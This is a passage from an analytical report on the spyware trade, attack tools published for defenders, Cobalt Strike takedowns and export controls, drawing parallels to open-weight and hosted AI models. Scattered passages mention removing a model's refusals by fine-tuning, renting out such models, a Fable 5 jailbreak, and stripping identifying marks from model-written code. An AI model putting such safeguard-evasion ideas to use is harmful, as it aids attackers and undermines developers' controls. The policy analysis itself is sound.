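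The contracts promised him more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million of it. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors also wanted him to repay $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. In May the court set restitution at $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up, Zero Day reported.

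None of this recovered the exploits. While he was still selling, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury announced that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner and several associates, including a suspected member of the TrickBot gang, whose botnet had helped to revive Emotet. According to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero-day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*, the sanctions were the first use of an American law against the theft of trade secrets.

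The sanctions block any property the targets have under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from doing business with them. They may have little effect on a Russian company that takes payment in cryptocurrency and sells to the Russian government. They could matter more for its associates in the Emirates and Uzbekistan, who may need foreign banks.

### Sanctions, visas and lawsuits

Governments have more influence over spyware firms with offices, lenders and Western staff. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with American technology. Within weeks the ratings agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. The next year L3Harris, Trenchant's parent company, dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

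The blacklisting hurt NSO but did not put it out of business. A group of American investors bought control of the company in 2025, and the company was still blacklisted in June 2026. The blacklisting also could not retrieve copies of Pegasus that governments had already bought. It may have done more to deter lenders and buyers from the industry than to stop anyone from using spyware.

In 2024 the United States began refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, starting with 13. It also imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware, and on its founder. The security company Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's servers drop after the sanctions, but it found new servers within months. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. Predator took much longer to recover than the booters,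 which mostly came back within days. However, one group of companies is weak evidence for how well sanctions work in general.

Spyware companies can also be hard to identify. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries that were involved in the trade. Only 49 were spyware vendors, and the rest included suppliers, holding companies and investors. Some vendors also kept changing names. Candiru, an Israeli firm that the American government put on the Entity List on the same day as NSO, used five names in its first six years. A 2025 update to the data found that the number of American investors had nearly tripled, to 31, so American money was going to some vendors while the American government punished others.

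Britain and France tried to bring more governments into the effort. In February 2024 they started the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools, and in April 2025 more than twenty states backed a voluntary code of practice. Supporters are expected to use such tools lawfully and to oversee both their own agencies and the companies that sell to them. Israel was not among the first supporters. The code's best prospect may be to influence demand, because governments are the industry's main customers, though a government that plans to spy on journalists has little reason to sign.

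Lawsuits can penalize a spyware vendor even when its home government protects it. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. WhatsApp won in late 2024, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), and a jury awarded damages the next year. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reported that in October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton reduced the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million but permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The ban may have been the heavier penalty, since NSO had told the court that a ban could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*.

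NSO appealed, and Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of violating the ban by sending WhatsApp users links to malicious websites (The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026)). In October Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp relied on testimony from one Meta engineer and chose to limit the detail in its evidence, presumably to avoid showing NSO how it detects attacks. This makes the ban harder to enforce, because proving one violation may require WhatsApp to reveal the methods it uses to detect later ones.

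### Secrecy before and after release

A developer with a closed model has much the same interest in secrecy as the owner of an exploit. It can charge for access because nobody else has the weights, so it pays for security even if no government requires it. The weights of a hosted model are easier to keep secret in one respect, because they stay on the developer's servers. An attacker has to send an exploit to the target's device, where somebody may capture it, as Google captured parts of Coruna.

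Exploits and model weights are both vulnerable to insiders. Trenchant's network was isolated from the internet, but that did not stop Williams, who was allowed to use it. Weights take longer to copy than an exploit, but even an uncompressed Kimi K3, at 5.6 terabytes, would fit on one large hard drive. Developers can limit how many people have access to the full file and watch for large transfers. They also have to consider who would lead an investigation into a leak, since Williams led Trenchant's.

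Keeping model weights secret probably delays attackers for less time than keeping an exploit secret. BUSBY's flaws stayed out of public view for years, whereas open-weight models have lately matched closed ones in three to ten months, depending on the test. The comparison is loose because a rival's model is a substitute with different weights, while someone who rediscovers a flaw has found the same flaw. That difference hardly matters to an attacker who only wants the capability.

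Publishing a model's weights ends both secrecy and exclusivity. It also removes the incentive to protect the file, because a person who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro loses nothing when someone else does too. The incentive can return when someone modifies the model. A criminal group that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own collection of exploits would have good reason to keep the result private, and might sell access without handing over the file. Others could still start from the same public weights, so the group's advantage would come from its data and skill.

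Sanctions might work against some companies that sell access to models for misuse. They would be most likely to work against a company that, like NSO, has a registered office, outside investors, staff who want to travel and customers who care about the law. A company selling automated hacking to governments could fit that description. Sanctions could scare off its lenders and cloud providers, and a platform whose users it attacked could sue.

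A small website that rents out a model with its refusals removed is more like a booter, a site that sells denial-of-service attacks, than a commercial spyware vendor. Its operator may be anonymous, take cryptocurrency and have no investors whom sanctions could scare off. A government would have to identify the operator before imposing sanctions, and by then a criminal charge might be more useful.

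Even a company that resembled NSO would depend less on suppliers if it used an open model. Patches keep disabling a spyware firm's exploits, so it needs a steady supply of new flaws, and sanctions can make brokers and researchers reluctant to sell to it. An open model's weights keep working without a supplier, so a company under sanctions could keep using them for as long as it had machines to run them on. It could also download a better model for free when one came out.

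## Attack tools published for defenders

Penetration testers often publish their attack tools for anyone to download, whereas the owner of a spyware product profits from keeping it secret. The testers' tools have to work as well as a criminal's, and criminals and spies download them too. These tools are the closest parallel to open-weight models in the malware record, because their makers released them on purpose and most of their users mean no harm.

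MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, part of a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, distinguishes tools from malware by what their makers intended, although the code in both may do much the same thing.

### Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike

Metasploit is a free collection of exploits that share one interface. Testers use it to check whether an intruder could actually get in through a known flaw. Mimikatz, also free, recovers passwords and other login secrets from the memory of a Windows machine. A company can use it to see how an intruder who controls one of its computers could log in to the rest, as NotPetya did.

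Testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already broken into a company's network, controlling machines remotely to see whether the defenders notice. Unlike the other two, it is a commercial product. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* reported that a licence cost $3,500, with annual renewals, and that the seller tried to vet every buyer and had to obey US export controls. The security company Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020 and still vets customers.

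A company that sells licences can refuse a buyer, knows who its customers are, and can sue people who copy the product. Someone who publishes a free tool gives up most of this control. But vetting buyers did not keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, who stole old versions and "cracked" them by disabling the licence check. Nexus Decode's *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) reported that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked versions. When Recorded Future collected data on more than 10,000 command-and-control servers in 2020, it found more for Cobalt Strike (1,441) than for the free tool Metasploit (1,122), according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

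The makers of Shellter, a tool for getting programs past antivirus software, also vet buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Popular industry security tool repurposed by cybercriminals to deploy infostealer malware* (2025) reported that criminals were nevertheless using it to deliver password-stealing malware from late April 2025.

### The dispute over publishing

Security professionals have argued for decades about whether to publish attack tools. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* describes one such argument, which began with Empire, a free framework for controlling Windows machines. Empire's developers expected spies and criminals to go on using it, and the security writer Richard Bejtlich asked why, then, they were still improving it. Andrew Thompson, of the security company Mandiant, accepted that testers need such tools but thought they should not be released on the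 public internet.

The critics' main argument is that every published tool spares attackers the work of writing their own. In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) adds that attackers can discard a free tool once defenders detect it, and can deny using it.

Amit Serper, another researcher in Miessler's account, replied that testers exist to make defenders better, and that spies deprived of Empire would write something nobody had seen before. Nexus Decode made the related argument that defenders can study a popular tool and learn to detect it, and added that restrictions would mostly hurt organisations that can't afford commercial tools. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* makes a consumer-protection argument that companies call their products secure, and outsiders show that they aren't by hacking them.

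Voluntary restraint is possible but rare. Salesforce stopped its own security team from publishing Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time to produce new malware from days to seconds, according to a case study from Santa Clara University. But most people who publish tools do so because they believe in sharing, so scriptjunkie doubts that appealing for restraint would change much.

Miessler argues that publication helps if the people under attack can learn from it. Many can't, because they have no security staff. Bejtlich cited a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organisations that had a chief information officer, and 35% of them had no security staff. Publishing an attack tool therefore mainly benefits organisations with competent defenders, while attackers can use it against everyone else.

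### Litvak's map

Both sides had argued mostly from experience until Litvak's *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) looked for published attack code inside real malware. Litvak, who worked at the Israeli security company Intezer, compiled dozens of free attack libraries (code that programmers build into larger programs) and recorded the patterns they produced. He then searched for those patterns in Intezer's malware database. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), the study covered 80 projects this way, plus 29 script-based tools taken from other companies' reports. But ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

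Attackers of every kind, from small gangs to state espionage groups, used the published code. They most often used remote-control programs and libraries that load code directly into a computer's memory. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving from one machine to another. Published password stealers were unpopular, apparently because criminal forums offered better ones. Attackers also rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use, even obviously powerful ones.

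Criminals made little use of the password stealers that researchers published because they already had a good supply of their own, which supports the defenders of publication. The critics have a better case against publishing remote-control programs, which give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next break-in. Litvak doubted for this reason that publishing them did much good.

The study cannot settle the dispute because it counts who used published code but does not estimate what they would have done without it. Litvak also said he knew of no hard data on the benefits. The map starts from malware that security companies had already caught and attributed, so it probably underrepresents groups with good private tools.

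Shared code can expose an attacker. In June 2020 Intezer searched for programs containing MemoryModule, a popular library, and found many samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But these samples had gone almost undetected until someone thought to search for the library.

Shared tools can also hide who is responsible for an attack. Turla, a Russian espionage group, spent two years using Metasploit for the first stage of its attacks. If an attempt failed, Turla withdrew, and investigators found only traces of a program that anybody could have downloaded. *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* (Hilt and Zahravi) lists 15 open-source testing tools that state groups have used, and notes that attackers who use them can blend in with legitimate testers.

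Litvak suggested that researchers who still want to publish make their tools difficult to use or build in odd values that defenders can search for. Mimikatz puts such a value in the digital tickets it can forge, which Windows networks accept as proof of a login. By default, the forged tickets stay valid for ten years, which is highly irregular.

### Whether publication speeds attacks or repairs

Publicly disclosing a software flaw seems to speed both patches and attacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used records of files on 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After the flaws became public, attacks on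 them increased by up to 100,000 times.

Both studies measured the disclosure of flaws, not the publication of exploits. A software maker can usually write a patch from a good description, while many attackers need working code. Publishing exploit code is therefore harder to justify than publishing a description, at least until most users have the patch. Testers would answer that they need an exploit to be sure the patch worked.

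Nexus Decode counts the Shadow Brokers' leak as a gain for security, because it led to fixes and let careful organisations protect themselves before WannaCry. The dates only partly support this, since Microsoft released its patch before the leak. The threat of publication may have prompted the patch, but the leak itself could not have, and it gave attackers the tools while many machines were still vulnerable.

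### The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike

Hackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's health service in 2021. Microsoft says they took over more than 80% of its IT system before demanding a ransom. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families that relied on cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Groups working for the Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian governments used cracked copies too.

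Banning Cobalt Strike would have taken it from the testers who pay for it, so Fortra went after the unlicensed copies. It first sent copyright complaints to the sites where people shared the copies, with limited effect. In TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse*, Bob Erdman of Fortra recalls that three Twitter feeds would appear for every two Telegram channels that closed.

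Microsoft then proposed a civil lawsuit, which moves faster than a criminal case. The suit was based on copyright, because the criminals were altering and misusing both companies' code. Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about attacks, joined to show the court that people were being hurt. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York gave the three permission to disrupt the criminals' servers and domains, much as in a botnet takedown.

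Fortra's most useful contribution was its customer records. A penetration tester's server looks much like a criminal's, but Fortra can check whether a licensed customer is running it. If not, an automated system sends notices to the hosting company until the server goes offline. Fortra also changed the software to block the methods used to crack older versions.

Police forces led by the National Crime Agency ran Operation Morpheus against malicious Cobalt Strike software in the last week of June 2024. The agency counted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of those instances (86%) were offline.

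### Fortra's 80%

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years, but gave no starting number or method. Erdman later told TechTarget that the figure refers to the systems that Fortra and its partners can observe daily. It therefore counts running servers, and omits cracked copies stored on criminals' disks and servers that their operators have hidden well.

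A daily count also depends on how long each server lasts, because on average it equals the number of new servers per day multiplied by their average lifetime. If criminals start 20 servers a day and each lasts 50 days, 1,000 are running at any time. If hosting companies then begin removing them after 10 days, the count falls by 80%, to 200, even though criminals are still starting 20 a day, or about 3,600 every six months.

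Something like this may explain part of Fortra's figure. Fortra says the average time from detecting a server to taking it down has dropped below one week in the United States and below two weeks worldwide, but it has not published the earlier average. Removing servers sooner is still worthwhile, since an intruder who loses one halfway through an attack may lose access to the victim, but it does not mean there are 80% fewer intruders.

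Spamhaus counts the malicious servers it identifies over six months, so shorter server lifetimes don't reduce its totals in the same way. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) found a 41% fall in Cobalt Strike misuse. Most of that fall must have come before Morpheus, which began in the last week of the period. But Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul–Dec 2025* still listed Cobalt Strike as the most common family, months after Fortra's announcement. The big drop in Spamhaus' data came in 2026.

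| Servers that Spamhaus identified | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 4,107 | 3,451 | 1,110 |
| Sliver | 1,177 | 1,904 | 3,008 |
| Havoc | 458 | 515 | 357 |
| All malware families | 17,258 | 21,425 | 14,952 |

Sliver and Havoc are free, open-source frameworks that do a similar job to Cobalt Strike. Spamhaus does not know whether the 68% fall in Cobalt Strike servers in 2026 came from the campaign, from attackers changing tactics, or from both. The table suggests that at least some attackers switched frameworks, since Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341. The number of servers for all three frameworks fell by 24%, less than the 30% fall for all malware, so their share of the total rose slightly. Erdman had already noticed similar tools becoming more common as Cobalt Strike declined.

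These totals can't show that the same people moved from one tool to the other, and they can change sharply for unusual reasons. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes one network that grew from one Cobalt Strike server to 407, then dropped to none, within three weeks in December 2025. Similar surges could have inflated the total for late 2025 and made the decline that followed look steeper.

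Some intruders wouldn't need to switch tools, because they already use several at once. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes one who kept access to a network for almost two months with Cobalt Strike, a rival commercial tool named Brute Ratel, and ordinary malware. The case also shows that defenders can take a long time to notice, or at least to respond to, a tool they know well.

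The campaign probably reduced criminal use of Cobalt Strike. The evidence that it reduced harm is much weaker, since none of these figures measures the number of victims. The campaign may also have pushed attackers towards tools that Fortra's method would not work on, such as Sliver. Sliver is free for anyone to copy, so there are no unlicensed copies to remove and no customer records to check a server against.

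### Open-weight models have no customer list

An open-weight model is more like Sliver than Cobalt Strike in this respect. Moonshot can't identify unauthorised copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it invited everyone to download the model. Its licence may forbid certain uses, but someone would have to observe those uses to enforce the terms.

Misuse of released model weights is harder to observe than misuse of Cobalt Strike. Investigators can find Cobalt Strike servers by scanning the internet, since the servers have to accept connections from infected machines. A person running a model on private hardware doesn't need to accept outside connections. If they leave the model's server open to the internet by mistake, a scan could reveal that a model is running there, but not whether they are using it to write ransomware.

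Lawmakers have tried to separate criminal tools from legitimate ones by their purpose. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* describes Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, which requires countries to outlaw programs designed or adapted primarily for committing certain computer crimes. That rule could cover a ransomware builder, but it would be difficult to apply to Metasploit and even more difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, though a derivative trained and sold specifically for break-ins might qualify. A complete ban on a popular open-weight model would remove the need to define misuse, but it would also bar far more legitimate users than Cobalt Strike has ever had.

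### Traces of tools and of models

Litvak could search for published libraries because their code appears, more or less intact, in the malware of everyone who borrows it. A model writes new code each time, and the same request can produce two quite different programs, so defenders have no fixed code to look for.

The model's code may still have recognizable features, like the style of comment that made Google suspect AI involvement in the Coruna attacks. But suspecting that a model wrote a comment doesn't identify which model, and anybody can delete comments. A developer could try to copy the Mimikatz trick by training its model to put an unusual mark in the code it writes. People who can fine-tune away a model's refusals could presumably also fine-tune away the mark, or have a second model rewrite the code. The mark might still help identify careless users, like those who left the LockBit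 builder on its default settings.

Other traces don't depend on who wrote the code. A program that takes passwords from a Windows machine's memory has to read that memory, whether the program is Mimikatz or new code written by a model, and security software can monitor for the attempt. This kind of detection produces more false alarms than matching known code, because legitimate programs sometimes do similar things. An intruder with a model may also use familiar tools. MITRE's catalogue includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexico's government in which the attackers used publicly available tools, which leave their usual traces when run.

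Litvak's other suggestion, to make published tools difficult to use, looks less promising now that a model can explain or adapt a difficult tool. Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's simulated attacks, argues in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that turning a published technique into a working attack used to take practice, and that defenders could use the delay. Models trained on the published research shorten that delay. Automated testing tools may do the same. When one called Villager appeared in July 2025, researchers at the security company Straiker told The Hacker News that attackers could adopt it, as they had Cobalt Strike.

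Fussell had long thought that the benefits of sharing usually outweighed the harm, but he is no longer sure they will continue to. He expects specialists to move their best new work into private groups, where AI companies can't collect it for training. That could keep some new techniques out of future models, but it would also make it harder for beginners to learn the trade. Decades of tools and explanations would still be online. Today's models were probably trained on much of that material, and deleting the pages would not remove it from weights that people have already downloaded.

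## Export controls on intrusion software and on model weights

Fortra has to obey US export controls when it sells Cobalt Strike, but Sliver's developers mostly do not, because Sliver is free to download and US export law exempts information that has already been made public. Under this rule, known as the published exclusion, the government can require a licence to send a file to one foreign customer, but not once the owner has posted the file for everyone.

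### PGP, Bernstein and Junger

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. US law then classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Federal investigators spent about three years on the case. By the time they dropped it in January 1996, without charging Zimmermann, people all over the world were using PGP.

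The controls covered software but not books. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, but not a disk containing source code from the book. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the following year. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

The controls had more effect on companies. Netscape gave its American customers a browser with 128-bit encryption keys, but its export version had only 40 secret bits per key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. At that speed, a 128-bit key would take roughly 3 × 10^26 times as long. The controls reduced the use of strong encryption for several years because businesses obeyed them, even though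 anyone could get a copy of PGP. They also left ordinary users less secure. As late as 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

Two lawsuits challenged the government's power to require a licence to publish code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, and sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system let officials block publication without clear standards, a firm deadline or proper review by a court. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with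 more judges, so it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000, a different appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code too. But the court said that because code also performs functions, the government may regulate it for a substantial reason, as long as the regulation restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

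Neither case ended the controls. The Commerce Department, which had taken over regulating encryption exports from the State Department, relaxed the controls in January 2000 while both cases were still in court. From then on, anyone could post encryption source code online without a licence, provided they told the government where it was.

### What counts as published

The exclusion is in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Unclassified software or technology counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from an open website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the rule to First Amendment values of free access to information and points to a similar exemption for "informational materials" in US sanctions law.

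A typical open-weight release easily meets this definition. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, was released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the model. A model whose licence bars redistribution would be a harder case.

Commerce wrote the exclusion and can make exceptions to it. Encryption code stayed controlled for years even when published. In 2020 Commerce made another exception, for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online. It could presumably do the same for the weights of a model it considered dangerous. An American who then posted those weights without a licence would be breaking the law, but the exception would not affect copies already downloaded.

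### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It had 41 members in 2013 and has had 42 since India joined. Each member enforces the lists through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. Members include the United States, Russia and most European Union countries. China and Israel are not members, although Israel has built much of the lists into its own law.

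In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments had obtained European spyware, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software". To meet the definition, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. Pegasus meets both requirements. The entry expressly excluded some legitimate tools that might otherwise qualify, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes.

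The members controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. A spyware company would therefore need a licence to export the console from which a police force runs its implants. The members did not control intrusion software itself, because that would have caught anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop.

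Security researchers worried mostly about the controls on "technology" for developing intrusion software. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product will usually send the company a working exploit and an explanation of how it works, which looks a lot like such technology. Wassenaar's lists exempt anything in the public domain, so the researcher could publish the exploit without a licence but might need one to report it privately to the company, even though private reporting is safer. In 2015 HP pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty over the rules.

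### The American rule takes eight years

The European Union put the entry on intrusion software into law at the end of 2014. In the United States, the Commerce Department published a draft rule on 20 May 2015 that went further than many researchers had expected. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that included zero-day exploits. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so an American researcher might have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google told the department that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

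Commerce received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and shelved the draft that summer. In early 2016 the government agreed to renegotiate the text with the other Wassenaar members. It brought security experts to the talks, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's bug bounty programme.

The members agreed on the main changes in December 2017. They exempted two things from licensing: technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack, and software that only delivers authorised updates. They also replaced the terms "operation" and "communication with", which could have covered ordinary defensive products, with the narrower "command and control".

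Commerce published its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies ship controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover countries such as Iran and North Korea. It also excludes most sales to government users in a longer list of countries, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission. By the time the rule took effect, most of the researchers' original objections had been met, but the process had taken more than eight years, and the spyware trade had grown in the meantime.

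### Did sales stop, move or become visible?

Nobody has published a count of spyware sales before and after 2013, so researchers have nothing like the attack data they used to judge the booter takedowns. Licensing records are a poor substitute. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent asked EU governments for their decisions on surveillance exports. Those that answered had approved more than 300 applications since 2014 and refused 14, but several governments, including Italy's, would not disclose their figures. A low refusal rate could mean that officials approved nearly everything, or that companies didn't apply for sales they expected officials to refuse. In the United States, licence applications are confidential by law, and a sale under the 2021 exception requires no application.

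The rest of the evidence comes from individual companies. Hacking Team, whose Flash exploit leaked in 2015, is the best documented because the same leak included its emails. They show that Italy halted the company's exports in the autumn of 2014 over human rights concerns, then relented after the company lobbied officials. Italy later gave it a general export authorisation but withdrew it in 2016, so each sale outside the EU needed its own licence. The company changed hands in 2019 and became Memento Labs. In 2025 Kaspersky identified a new spyware product from Memento Labs, so the business had survived both the leak and the loss of its general authorisation.

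The Munich spyware maker FinFisher is the clearest example of a company that closed. Germany said it had issued no licences for this kind of software since 2015, yet in 2017 FinFisher's product turned up on a fake website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. Campaign groups and journalists filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and police searched the company's offices the following year. FinFisher filed for insolvency in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former executives with selling to Turkey without a licence. The export rule made it possible to charge them, but it had not prevented the sale. Prosecutors got involved only because outsiders had found the spyware and traced it to FinFisher.

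Israel's defence ministry licensed most of NSO's exports, including some to governments that used the company's Pegasus spyware on journalists and dissidents, so in this case the state helped choose the customers. Licensing also let Israel restrict sales quickly. In November 2021, the month the United States blacklisted NSO, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries its cyber firms could sell to from 102 to 37.

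Some of the trade also moved to other countries. The founder of Intellexa, the group behind Predator, built his business in Cyprus and Greece after leaving Israel, and the Greek government later admitted licensing a sale to Madagascar. Export rules weren't the only reason for these moves, but a company that can relocate can choose which government licenses its exports.

Licensing let governments delay particular sales and prosecute a company that ignored the rules, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the total amount of spying. Licensing also requires a seller and a buyer, and someone who publishes a file has no particular buyer.

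### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce Department's list of export-controlled items, under entry ECCN 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. Companies could not send them at all to the most restricted group of countries, which included China, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or a short list of close allies could store the weights, and they had to use data centres with strict security.

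The threshold measures training computation, which only loosely tracks a model's ability. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so a model of its design would need about 160 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11)) to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that used less computation to match the ability of a model above the threshold could have stayed outside the rule, even with a closed model.

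The rule exempted published weights of any size. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because restricting them would achieve little when a better model was free. An American developer that could not legally send its weights to a company in Shanghai could therefore have published them for anyone to download. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says published weights were exempted because they are practically impossible to contain. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds a political reason, the backlash against a Californian bill for including open models.

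On 13 May 2025, two days before developers had to comply with the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress' audit office, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule, which was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still be liable for ignoring it. The confusion lasted until 19 November 2026, when a rule mainly about chips formally removed ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

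### The June 2026 directive

Commerce next tried to control access to models rather than their weights. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, says it did so by midnight.

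Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the method find a few minor, already known flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Moussouris, who reviewed the research for Anthropic, also concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to the think tank CEPA.

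The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers but had never used one so broadly. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a provision on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners of every nationality.

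It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. Under the regulations, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't treat handing over the program as releasing its source code.

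Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 two weeks later, letting approved organisations use it, and both models were available again on 1 July. No court had ruled on the theory by then, although at least one company had sued.

The directive was extremely effective at reducing use, taking two leading models offline worldwide within seven hours. It is less clear whether it reduced harm, because defenders lost access to the models too. The directive worked only because both models ran on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, it could not have stopped other people from running the models.

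Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day as a free download. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this a response to the directive, and Z.ai did advertise it as a model that no border could cut off. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says only that the releases came at almost exactly the same time. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the directive affected at most the release date and the advertising. GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute, since its cyber skills were months behind those of the best closed models.

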